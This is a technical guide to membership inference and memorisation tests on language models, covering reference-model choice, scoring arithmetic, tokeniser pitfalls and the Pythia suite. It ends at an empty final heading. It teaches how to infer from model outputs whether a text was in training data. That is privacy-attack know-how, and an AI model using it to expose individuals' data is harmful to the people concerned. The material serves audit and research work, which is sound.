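# Choosing reference models for memorisation and membership tests on language models

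## What a reference model adds to a perplexity score

A membership test uses a language model's outputs to infer whether a given text was in the model's training data. Researchers usually call this a "membership inference attack" because the work grew out of privacy and security research. Most tests start from the probability the model gives to the text, which is hard to interpret on its own because a model also gives high probability to plenty of text that was never in its training data. Testers therefore often compare the score from the model under test, called the target model, with the score from a second model, called the reference model. The reference model's score estimates how predictable the text is, regardless of whether the target model was trained on it. Testers often use small open models such as Pythia, whose weights and training data are public, as reference models.

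### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where "blue" or "clear" is a likely next word and "refrigerator" is not. To score a text, a tester runs it through the model and records the probability of each token that actually comes next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the text. This product is very small for a long text, so testers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, and the sum is the text's log-likelihood.

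Loss is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, usually averaged over the tokens. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, to bring this loss down on the training texts. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, the log-likelihood is −4.16, the loss is 1.39 per token and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had given four tokens equal probability at each step, so a low perplexity means the text was predictable to the model.

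Texts in the target model's training data are members, and all others are non-members. Training lowers the loss on members, so the simplest membership test labels a text a member if its loss falls below some threshold.

### Why people run the tests

Much of the urgency comes from copyright disputes. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, most of them about training on protected works. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. An English court reached the opposite result for the image generator Stable Diffusion. A claimant with no evidence that a work was in the training data may not get to argue that the model contains a copy. Advocate General Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised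 the EU's Court of Justice to treat a Hungarian court's questions about training as hypothetical, partly on the ground that nothing supported the assumption that the publisher's articles had been used to train Google's Gemini models.

Whether a person's record was in a model's training data can itself be private information. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model built from the health records of cancer patients, where anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns the diagnosis. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's privacy authorities, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting that data out of it is insignificant.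 In a webinar the following April, the EDPB secretariat (2025) listed resistance to membership inference among the things an authority can examine when a company claims that its model is anonymous.

Developers can use the same evidence to check their benchmarks, because a benchmark stops measuring ability once its answers are in the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a set of 500 programming problems taken from public code repositories. OpenAI prompted one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and each could reproduce the official fix or verbatim details of the problem for some tasks. The company has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Tests that use a model's probabilities aim to detect fainter traces of training data than prompting does, since prompting exposes only what a model will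 recite.

Those traces are called memorisation, which is what a model retains of a particular training text beyond what it could predict from general knowledge of similar text. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) similarly distinguishes "unintended memorization", which is information about a specific dataset, from generalisation, which is information about the process that produces such data. Membership depends only on whether a text was in the training set, so a text can easily be a member even if the finished model has memorised almost none of it.

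### Why a low perplexity proves little

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, ran into this problem as soon as they looked for memorised text in OpenAI's GPT-2 models. They generated 200,000 passages from the largest version, GPT-2 XL, and sorted them by perplexity. The passages with the lowest perplexity included the full text of the MIT licence, a permission notice included with much free software, and the user guidelines of a streaming site called Vaughn Live, which turned up several hundred times. The model had certainly memorised these in some sense. But such licences occur thousands of times in the training data, so a low perplexity on one of them doesn't show whether any particular document was there.

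Other passages near the top were not memorised. Most repeated a phrase, such as "I love you", over and over. Once a phrase has appeared a few times in a row, a language model tends to give high probability to another repeat, whatever the phrase is. Counting from 1 to 100 is similarly predictable.

A second language model would predict these passages easily too, because they all have low difficulty. A text's difficulty is how hard it is to predict for a model that never trained on it. Difficulty varies enormously between texts, and the effect of training on any one text can be tiny. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured that effect in OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters (weights) from the Allen Institute for AI. A single exposure to a new document late in training raised the document's log-likelihood by 0.022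 per token on average, which lowers perplexity by about 2%. The ordinary difference in perplexity between a form letter and a mathematics paper is many times larger, so a test that uses raw perplexity mostly measures differences in difficulty.

### What the target would have scored without the text

A tester therefore needs the score that the target would have given the text if its developer had left the text out of the training data. The exact counterfactual, which is the same model trained in the same way on the same data without that text, would give this score. Subtracting the counterfactual's log-likelihood from the target's cancels out the difficulty of the text, because both models score the same text.

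*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) defines memorisation using this idea. The counterfactual memorisation of a text is the difference in expected performance on it between models trained with the text and models trained without it. To estimate this, the researchers trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models had therefore trained on any given document and 300 had not, so the same 400 models could be used to estimate memorisation for every document in a collection. The researchers measured performance as the share of tokens that a model's top guess got right.

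The scores separated texts much as one would hope. A news report printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that weren't. Two near-identical notices about stock options, of a kind that websites generate from a template, scored below 0.04, because removing one from the training data changes little when similar notices remain. Very hard texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them hadn't learned them. The definition is still in use, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it.

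Four hundred training runs are practical only for small models, and Zhang and colleagues' average over random subsets describes a training method more than any one finished model. Banaei and colleagues came close to the exact counterfactual for a single finished model, using the material the Allen Institute publishes. They re-ran the last 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with 7,814 chosen documents swapped in, and compared the result with the institute's released model, whose training data was otherwise identical. A tester working on somebody else's model has no matching model trained without the documents in question, and uses a reference model instead. How well the comparison works depends on how closely the reference model resembles that missing model.

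### The GPT-2 study

Carlini and colleagues provided an early example of using a reference model with a large language model, to screen out boilerplate such as licences and repetitive text such as love letters. They reasoned that a second model that captures the general likelihood of text will also give such passages high probability. The passages that deserve attention are those whose likelihood under the target model is unexpectedly high compared with their likelihood under the second model.

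"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (Carlini et al., 2021) describes two ways to find a suitable second model. One is to train it on entirely separate data, so that the two models are unlikely to memorise the same rare texts. The other is to use a much smaller model trained on the same data, on the conjecture that it has less capacity for memorisation and will not have memorised rare passages that the large one did. The paper takes the second approach, using models that OpenAI had already trained. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-2 Small and Medium, trained on the same 40 gigabytes of web text, have roughly 120 million and 340 million.

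The full experiment used three sets of 200,000 passages, each 256 tokens long. For the first set the researchers gave GPT-2 XL nothing but a marker for the start of a text. For the second they made the opening tokens much more random, to get more variety. For the third they prompted the model with 5 to 10 tokens of text from the web. They ranked each set in six ways:

- by perplexity under GPT-2 XL alone;
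- by the ratio of its log-perplexity to that of Small, and likewise to that of Medium;
- by comparison with the size of the passage after compression with zlib, a common file-compression program;
- by comparison with GPT-2 XL's own perplexity on the passage in lower case;
- by the lowest perplexity in any stretch of 50 tokens.

In "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", researchers picked 100 passages from the top 1,000 in each of 18 rankings of GPT-2 output. They searched the web for the passages by hand and had OpenAI check them against the training data. Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 were distinct memorised texts.

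Memorised passages among the 100 inspected:

| Ranking | No prompt | No prompt, more random opening | Prompt from the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Ratio to GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Ratio to GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Best 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |

Perplexity alone came last in every column. Small did better than Medium as a reference model in all three, which fits the conjecture about capacity, though with 100 passages per cell the gaps are only suggestive. Better support for the conjecture came from a single web page that listed Reddit links, each a different number of times. GPT-2 XL reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, Medium reproduced about half of those, and Small reproduced none. When the researchers supplied the first six characters of each link's identifier,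 Small produced only one link, which occurred 359 times.

Although zlib is not a language model, it had the most hits in every column. The kind of text it found explains much of this. It mostly found news headlines, licence files and strings repeated across forums, and only one random-looking string such as an identifier or a key. The comparison with Small found 13 such strings, and the comparison with Medium found 10. For someone worried about a private detail in one document, Small was the better reference despite having fewer hits overall.

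### Difficulty calibration

A year later, Watson and colleagues named the general method "difficulty calibration". It takes any membership score for an example and subtracts the average score that the example gets on one or more models trained on the same kind of data. They credited Long and colleagues (2018) with an earlier version and counted the GPT-2 rankings as another. Their experiments used classifiers, which assign labels to images or table rows, so the figures do not carry over directly to language models, but they do show that the gain is uneven. Calibration raised the loss test's AUC (a measure of ranking, explained below) from 0.676 to 0.731 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but lowered it slightly on the related CIFAR-100, from 0.911 to 0.903.

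Calibration can also create errors. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) reports that it raises the scores of some non-members with medium or high loss. This can happen when the target model predicts a non-member text badly and the reference model predicts it even worse. The text then gets a high calibrated score, although its raw loss would have correctly classified it as a non-member.

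### Measuring a test, and the cost of a false accusation

The AUC of a test is the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member. Suppose three members score 8, 5 and 2, and three non-members score 6, 3 and 1. They form nine pairs, the member has the higher score in six of them, and the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. A test that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", after the graph from which statisticians usually compute it.)

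AUC describes the ranking as a whole, whereas an accuser has to pick a threshold and stand by the texts above it. The more useful figure for that purpose is the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, or TPR at 1% FPR. Take 1,000 known non-members, set the threshold so that only ten of them exceed it, and see what share of the members do. The two figures can come far apart. With a nearly exact counterfactual as the reference, Banaei and colleagues got an AUC of 0.767, which sounds serviceable. With one threshold for all kinds of document, their TPR at 1% FPR was 3.8%, so the test would miss 962 members in every 1,000. (The 33.5% "true positive rate" in the GPT-2 study is a different quantity: it is the share of inspected candidates that were memorised.)

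*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues for judging tests this way. It compares two hypothetical tests, one that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first can expose anyone. In the paper's experiment on an image classifier, the plain loss test was right 60% of the time overall, but 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely to be members.

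Even a 1% false-positive rate is high when most candidates are non-members. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, 500 of which were in the training data. At Banaei and colleagues' rates, the test flags 19 of the 500 members and 95 of the 9,500 non-members, so five out of six flagged articles were not in the training data.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that the false-positive rate relevant to an accusation is the chance that the developer's model would still have tested positive if it had been trained without this text. Measuring that rate would mean retraining the model many times without the text, which no outsider can do for a commercial model. A rate measured on other texts is a different quantity and may be much lower. They accept tests that the owner set up before publication, for instance by adding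 a random nine-digit identifier to each article. The owner can then check whether the model gives the real identifier a lower loss than unused ones that were equally likely to be chosen. If the real one ranks first among 1,000 equally likely candidates, the probability of a false alarm is at most one in 1,000. The unused identifiers provide the comparison that would otherwise require a reference model.

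## How to compute the comparison between target and reference

To compare a target with a reference, a tester runs the same text through both models, adds up the log-probabilities each one gives, and subtracts. The arithmetic is simple, but the effect is small enough for careless scoring to hide it. The gain of 0.022 per token that Banaei and colleagues measured after one exposure adds up to only 6.6 for a text of 300 tokens. (These are natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

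### Scoring the text under both models

The first step is to save the text as a fixed string of bytes, so that both models score the same input. Even a curly apostrophe in place of a straight one changes the tokens. If the tester knows how the developer formatted the training data, the text should follow that format. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2020) describes the format of the public text collection used to train the Pythia models. For example, each Wikipedia article starts with its title and a blank line, and Stack Exchange posts carry the labels "Q:" and "A:".

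The format of the scored text can greatly change the measured effect of training. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers into the training data as text derived from LaTeX, the typesetting code in which the papers were written. When they scored the same papers as text extracted from PDF files, the effect was only about a third as large. They scored chat-tuned versions of the model on the raw document, without the markers that normally surround a user's message.

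A model accepts a limited number of tokens at once (1,024 for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3), so the tester must cut a long text into windows. Gao and colleagues cut each document into consecutive windows so that the model scores every token exactly once. Tokens early in a window have little text before them and are harder to predict, so a reference with shorter windows will do worse on a long document for reasons unrelated to membership. Both models should get the same windows, short enough for the smaller limit. If the models split text into tokens differently, the tester should cut at fixed byte positions, because 1,000 tokens won't cover the same stretch of text in both.

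The first token needs separate handling. Nothing comes before it, so a model can only give it a probability if the tester supplies a marker for the start of a text. Only some developers train their models with such a marker, and scoring software may add it for one model but not the other, in which case the first token counts towards only one of the two sums. An opening token with a probability of 1 in 3,000 contributes 8 nats, which is more than the 6.6 nats that the test is meant to detect. Banaei and colleagues dropped the first position of every window for all their models. If the models use different tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens), their first tokens may differ in length, so it is safer to drop the whole first word from both sums.

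Both models should also run in the same software at the same numerical precision. Banaei and colleagues scored 1,121 documents with two implementations of the same model at 16-bit precision. The two averages for a document typically differed by 0.0002 nats per token, but the largest gap was 0.0029, more than a tenth of the effect of one exposure.

The log-probability of every token is worth saving, because most membership scores are computed from these values. *Fast-MIA* (Takahashi and Ishihara, 2025) describes a software library that stores them and reuses them across tests, which reduced the runs needed for eight kinds of test on a 30-billion-parameter model from 17 to 10.

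### Difference or ratio

The sum of the log-probabilities with its sign reversed is the text's cost to a model, in nats. If the text has B bytes, the reference score is

reference score = (cost to reference − cost to target) / (B × ln 2).

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits, so the score is a difference in bits per byte. A higher score is stronger evidence of membership. Here are three invented texts of 1,000 bytes each:

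| Text | Cost to target (nats) | Cost to reference (nats) | Target's bits per byte | Difference in bits per byte | Target's cost ÷ reference's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: legal boilerplate | 200 | 210 | 0.289 | 0.014 | 0.95 |
| B: obscure forum post | 520 | 640 | 0.750 | 0.173 | 0.81 |
| C: repetitive server log | 60 | 100 | 0.087 | 0.058 | 0.60 |

Subtracting the target's loss from the reference's gives 0.173 for B and 0.014 for A, so B looks more like a member. The difference for A is small because the reference's loss on it is almost as low as the target's, although raw loss alone would make A look much more like a member than B. Real differences are usually much smaller than B's. If a token covers about four bytes, the 0.022 nats per token from one exposure is 0.008 bits per byte. A gap like B's would suggest many exposures, or a reference that is worse at predicting forum posts.

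The last column is the score that Carlini and colleagues used on GPT-2, which divides the target's log-perplexity by the reference's, so lower values are stronger evidence. The models in that study shared a tokeniser, so the token counts cancel and the ratio of log-perplexities equals the ratio of negative log-likelihoods. This score ranks C first and B second, while the difference reverses that order. The target's negative log-likelihood is 120 nats below the reference's on B and only 40 below on C, but those 40 are a larger share of the reference's total for C. The ratio therefore tends to rank texts higher when the reference already predicts them well, and it becomes unstable when the reference's negative log-likelihood is close to zero. The difference is easier to interpret because, if the reference were the exact counterfactual, it would equal the amount by which training on the text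 raised the text's log-likelihood.

The names in the literature are confusing. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) divides the text's likelihood under the target by its likelihood under the reference. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference in log-likelihoods, so a "likelihood ratio" normally ranks texts as the unnormalised difference does. Banaei and colleagues likewise use "reference ratio" for a difference in average log-likelihood. They add that one version of LiRA, a well-known likelihood-ratio test, reduces to the same difference. LiRA normally uses many models trained without the text to estimate how much the text's score varies. With a single reference and the same assumed variation for every text, it ranks texts exactly as the difference does.

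The sign convention also varies between papers. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the reference's loss from the target's, which reverses the sign, so members should have low scores and B would score −0.173. Using the wrong sign turns an AUC of 0.6 into 0.4, so an AUC below 0.5 is a reason to check the sign. Such an AUC can also be genuine. Duan and colleagues got 0.46 when they applied a plain loss test to two OLMo models on Reddit posts.

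### When the tokenisers differ

Suppose the target's tokeniser splits text B into 200 tokens and the reference's splits it into 260. Most software reports the average loss per token, which is 520/200 = 2.60 for the target and 640/260 = 2.46 for the reference. The target appears to predict B less well than the reference does, although it gave the text a far higher probability. The comparison has changed sign, so a strong candidate looks like a non-member. The ratio of log-perplexities has the same problem, since it rises from 0.81 to 1.06.

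*Objective vs. Search* (2026), a study of tokeniser design, describes this as a bias against tokenisers that produce shorter sequences, because they spread the same cost over fewer tokens. Bits per byte avoids the problem because the number of bytes depends only on the text. Gao and colleagues give the conversion from an average loss per token:

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × loss per token / ln 2.

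For text B this gives 0.750 for the target and 0.923 for the reference, and the difference is 0.173 again.

Gao and colleagues preferred bytes to characters because what counts as a character is ambiguous in Unicode, the standard for encoding text. Several published results labelled "bits per character" are really in bits per byte, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). Words also work as a unit if the tester splits the text at spaces. The evaluation program lm-eval, described in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), reports bits per byte, perplexity per byte and perplexity per word.

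The choice between nats per token and bits per byte can affect how texts rank, even when both models share a tokeniser. GPT-2's tokeniser produces 0.20 tokens per byte on the Pile's grant abstracts and 0.81 on its mathematics problems, according to Gao and colleagues. A gain of 0.02 nats per token therefore equals about 0.006 bits per byte on the grant abstracts and 0.023 on the mathematics problems. Either unit is valid, but a tester should choose one before seeing the results and be wary of ranking very different kinds of text together.

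Bits per byte doesn't remove every effect of the tokeniser. A model gives some probability to every way of splitting a sentence into tokens, but its tokeniser produces only one of them. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) points out that the probability of the other splits is lost, and that adding it back would take too much computation. The amount lost can differ between the target and the reference. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well language models fit different kinds of text, recommends a single shared vocabulary where possible and bits per byte as the best compromise otherwise. So, all else being equal, a reference with the target's tokeniser is better.

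Mismatched tokenisers also distort the result when a tester averages several references. Suppose a second reference also assigns B a total loss of 640 nats, but splits it into 200 tokens. Its loss is 3.20 per token, against 2.46 for the first reference. The target's loss is 2.60 per token, so B looks like a member when compared with the second reference and a non-member when compared with the first, even though both references assign the text the same total loss. The average of the two per-token scores mostly reflects how the tokenisers split this text.

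This mismatch varies with the kind of text, so subtracting a constant won't fix it. For example, Pythia's tokeniser has extra tokens for runs of spaces that the older GPT-Neo models lack, so the mismatch between them is probably larger on indented code than on prose. Duan and colleagues tried eight reference models against Pythia and found that averaging their scores worked poorly. They suggest that tokeniser differences may be part of the reason. A tester should convert every model's loss to bits per byte before averaging.

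### Token-by-token differences

When the target and reference share a tokeniser, a tester can subtract their log-probabilities at each token to see where in the text the target predicts better. This requires exactly the same tokens in the same positions. Banaei and colleagues ensured this by storing each document's token IDs once and giving every model the same IDs. When the tokenisers differ, the smallest units a tester can compare fairly are stretches of text that begin and end at the same byte under both tokenisers, which are often whole words.

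The individual differences also show how noisy the average is. An average over a short post is usually less reliable than one over a long paper, and the plain reference score ignores this. Banaei and colleagues' standardised ratio divides the average difference by its standard error:

standardised ratio = d̄ / (s / √T_eff), where T_eff = T / τ and τ = 1 + 2 × Σ ρₖ.

Here d̄ is the average of the token differences (target minus reference), s is their standard deviation and T is the number of tokens. The correction τ is needed because neighbouring differences tend to be correlated. If the target has memorised a phrase, for example, it will do better on several tokens in a row, and those tokens aren't independent evidence. ρₖ is the correlation between differences k tokens apart, and the sum runs over k up to a cutoff that the method sets from the data. In their experiment the median τ was 1.34,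 so a typical document counted as if it had about three-quarters of its tokens.

For example, take a text of 1,000 tokens with an average difference of 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a τ of 1.34. The effective number of tokens is 746, the standard error is 0.018 and the score is 1.1. A text with the same average difference, standard deviation and τ but 4,000 tokens scores 2.2. Dividing by the standard error improved detection at strict thresholds when the reference was close to the target, but it favours long texts if one threshold applies to texts of every length.

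A tester has to set the threshold for the result from the scores of known non-members, not from a significance table as with a textbook test statistic. Non-members in the experiment averaged 3.2 instead of the zero that such a table assumes, because training on other documents of the same kind had raised their likelihood too. The usual one-sided cutoff for 1% false positives, 2.33, would have flagged 48% of them.

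A tester can also use the differences at only some of the tokens. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, study models trained further on a smaller dataset, and use the original model as the reference. They keep only the tokens where the target's top guess is wrong, add up the positive differences, and divide by the total size of the negative ones. For example, differences of +0.6, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 at four such tokens give a score of 0.9/0.3 = 3. They reason that both models usually predict the easy tokens well whether or not the text is a member, so the hard tokens provide more evidence. The score beat a plain comparison of losses in most of their tests, though further training on a small dataset leaves much stronger traces than the original training does.

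### Scores that need no reference

Sometimes no suitable reference exists. There may be no good public data from which to build one, as Mattern and colleagues note for medicine, or every available model has probably trained on the text already. A tester can then use scores that need only the target and the text. These scores are also useful as baselines. Duan and colleagues recommend comparing any new test with both methods that adjust for difficulty and methods that don't, since the pattern of results can reveal that the members and non-members differ in kind. The scores are weak evidence on their own. All those that Banaei and colleagues tried performed close to chance once members and non-members were equally difficult.

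Mattern and colleagues express membership tests in a common form, where a text is classified as a member if the target model's loss on it, minus a difficulty score, falls below a threshold. The difficulty score can be a reference model's loss on the same text. Other tests estimate difficulty in a different way or don't estimate it at all.

**zlib.** This score divides the target's loss on a text by the text's compressed size in bytes, which serves as the measure of difficulty. The compressor detects strings that repeat within the text but not strings that are common elsewhere, so the score corrects for "I love you" repeated fifty times but not for a standard licence. If text A compresses to 500 bytes and text B to 550, the target's loss per compressed byte is 0.40 nats for A and 0.95 for B, and the boilerplate ranks first again.

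There are two versions of the zlib score. Carlini and colleagues, like Duan and colleagues, divide the average loss per token by the compressed size, while Banaei and colleagues use the total. With the average, a text twice as long gets roughly half the score and looks more like a member. This hardly mattered for Carlini and colleagues because all their passages had 256 tokens, but on texts of mixed lengths the total is the better choice. (Their lower-case test uses the version without capitals as its measure of difficulty.)

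*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) proposes **Min-K%**, which averages the log-probabilities of only the K% least likely tokens, on the assumption that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words with very low probability under the model. With K set to 20, a ten-token text whose two lowest log-probabilities are −6 and −3 scores −4.5. The paper tried values of K from 10 to 50 and settled on 20, which later work often uses. Min-K% leaves out the easy tokens but has no separate measure of difficulty, so a text full of rare names will still score low even if the model trained on it.

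**Min-K%++.** Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Min-K%++*, add a measure of difficulty at each position, based on how uncertain the target itself is there. Before choosing the lowest K%, the tester replaces each log-probability with

(log p − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all the tokens that could have come next, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is. Suppose the actual next token had a probability of 0.1. If the model gave the other 0.9 to a single token, the score is −3, because the model was confident and wrong. If it spread the 0.9 evenly over 18 tokens, the score is +3, because the actual token was the model's top guess in a very uncertain spot. Min-K% treats the two cases alike.

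Computing μ and σ requires the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which a commercial service may not provide. Banaei and colleagues also tried a simpler version, "surprise", which averages log p − μ over all the tokens without dividing by σ or keeping only the lowest scores.

**Neighbouring texts.** Mattern and colleagues make slightly altered copies of the text, then take the target's loss on the original and subtract its average loss on the copies. That average serves as the measure of difficulty. If the replacement words fit as well as the original ones, a model that never saw the text should find all the versions about equally likely, so a much lower loss on the original suggests that the target was trained on it.

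The replacements come from BERT, a model that fills in missing words. If "great" is removed from "The movie was great", BERT may well suggest "bad", which changes the meaning, so Mattern and colleagues leave the original word in place and blur BERT's internal representation of it. They made 100 neighbours of each text, each with one word changed, so each test takes 101 passes through the target. A comparison with a reference takes one pass through each model. The method also depends on good replacements, because a clumsy one raises the neighbour's loss and makes the original look memorised.

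## What the Pythia models offer as references, and what to check first

A reference score is easier to interpret when the tester can look up what the reference model trained on. Few developers publish that information, but the research group EleutherAI released the Pythia models with a full record of their training so that others could study how the data affects a model.

### Sizes, steps and checkpoints

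*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size once on the Pile and once on a deduplicated copy, with near-identical documents removed. The names of the models trained on the deduplicated copy end in "-deduped".

Every Pythia model trained for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, for a total of about 300 billion tokens. All the models in a series trained on the same batches in the same order, so at step 50,000 the smallest and the largest had trained on the same text.

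EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model, copies of the weights at different points in training. There is one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one from every thousandth step. EleutherAI also published the tokenised data and a script that rebuilds the batches, so a tester can read the data used to train a model at any step. The models use the tokeniser from GPT-NeoX-20B, an earlier EleutherAI model, and the tokeniser's vocabulary is based on the Pile.

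With this tokeniser the standard Pile has 334 billion tokens, so the standard models stopped training about a tenth short of one full pass. Finding a document in the Pile therefore doesn't prove that a standard Pythia model trained on it. Biderman and colleagues urge anyone studying the effect of the data to check the rebuilt batches.

The deduplicated Pile has about 207 billion tokens, so the Pythia models trained on it went through it roughly one and a half times. At 2.1 million tokens per step, the first pass ends near step 98,700. The checkpoint at step 99,000 has been trained on almost all of the data once, while the final model has been trained on about 45% of it twice. The earlier checkpoint is therefore the better reference for a tester who wants equal exposure to every document.

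### What the Pile contains

Gao and colleagues assembled the Pile from 22 sources totalling 825 GiB of text. They repeated the sources they considered better to give them more weight, so one pass through the standard Pile includes some up to three times. In the table, the number after each source is how many times it occurs in one pass, and the shares include these repeats.

| Kind of text | Sources | Share |
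|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Common Crawl (1), pages linked from Reddit (2) | 28% |
| Research | PubMed Central (2), arXiv (2), PubMed abstracts (2), PhilPapers (2), US health grant abstracts (2) | 27% |
| Books | Books3 (1.5), Project Gutenberg (2.5), BookCorpus2 (1.5) | 15% |
| Code and technical discussion | GitHub (1), Stack Exchange (2), Ubuntu chat logs (2), Hacker News (2) | 14% |
| Law and patents | US court opinions (1.5), US patent backgrounds (2) | 10% |
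| Speech and email | Film subtitles (1.5), YouTube subtitles (2), European Parliament proceedings (2), Enron emails (2) | 3% |
| Other | English Wikipedia (3), generated mathematics problems (2) | 3% |

These repeats give a standard model more chances to memorise a Wikipedia article than a GitHub file. They probably also account for most of what deduplication removed. Without them, the Pile would have about 220 billion tokens, close to the 207 billion in the deduplicated version.

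Shuffling scatters the sequences of a long document across the training run. The average book in Books3, for example, is 538 KiB, or roughly 80 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a tester will usually find parts of a particular book at many points in training.

The Pile's text ends in 2020, so it can't include anything first written in 2021 or later. The pages linked from Reddit run up to 2020, but the parliamentary proceedings end in 2012 and the Gutenberg books all date from before 1919. Gao and colleagues also held back two random samples, each 0.1% of the data, for validation and testing. These are a convenient source of non-members similar to the training data, although Gao and colleagues warn that some may have duplicates in the training portion.

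The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-12b* links to the Pile's official website and a community mirror for the raw text. Those links may not last, because the Pile's Books3 section came from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, and includes modern published books. EleutherAI also hosts tokenised copies of the Pile on Hugging Face. Its repository guide, in a March 2025 copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, recommends using these rather than tokenising the Pile again, because they preserve the training order. The guide also gives a checksum for detecting changed or corrupted files. The files take up hundreds of gigabytes, so a tester should allow time to download and check them.

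### Extra seeds and older releases

Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. A number called the seed fixes both. The original Pythia models all used the seed 1234. EleutherAI later trained nine more versions at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) on the standard Pile. The *PolyPythias* collection includes these models and a record of the training data for each seed. A tester can score a text under all ten versions of a small reference model to see how much the score depends on the seed.

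The third-party research note Pythia Paths reports that two of the 410-million-parameter Pythia runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in loss during training. It also reports that until late February 2026 the repositories called pythia-14m and pythia-31m held models trained on the deduplicated Pile. Any comparison of those models with the nine extra seeds therefore varied the data as well as the seed. EleutherAI has since put standard models under those names and moved the old ones, but its card for *Pythia-14M-deduped* still says that no standard version exists. The 70- and 160-million-parameter sets have neither problem.

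There is also an older release of the main suite, marked "v0". EleutherAI retrained all the models in early 2023 to remove inconsistencies between sizes. In v0, three sizes were trained with batches twice as large as the rest. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, fell to zero for the two largest models but only to a tenth of its starting value for the others. Biderman and colleagues reran their experiments on the new models and report only those results.

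In the v0 checkpoints for the three sizes trained with larger batches, the label "step1000" refers to step 500, when the model had seen as many tokens as the others had at step 1,000. EleutherAI also renamed the models in January 2023 to count all their parameters, so "Pythia 1.3B" in a paper refers to the model now called 1.4B, and "13B" refers to the one now called 12B.

### Why the suite suits a reference, and its limits

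A tester can use Pythia's training record to check whether the reference was trained on the test text, how often and at which steps. If it was, a checkpoint from before the first exposure may still be usable. The eight sizes let a tester vary the reference's capacity while keeping its training data the same. Anyone can download the weights and repeat the calculation, which may not be possible with a commercial model that its owner can change or withdraw.

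Pythia's main drawback is how much it differs from current models. Its training text covers no events after 2020 and is almost all in English. It trained on 300 billion tokens, while the Allen Institute's later OLMo 2 models trained on about 4 trillion. A current target will predict most text better than Pythia does, whether or not the target trained on that text, so a positive reference score is not evidence of membership by itself. Biderman and colleagues chose consistency across sizes over performance, and found that Pythia performed about as well as OPT and BLOOM, two model families from 2022.

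Overlap with Pythia's training data is a problem for older targets, because many of them were also trained on the Pile, and their documentation may omit this. Biderman and colleagues extracted training data from Jurassic-1, a commercial model from AI21 Labs, and discovered that it had been trained on the Pile. Its developers then confirmed this privately.

### A test based on training order

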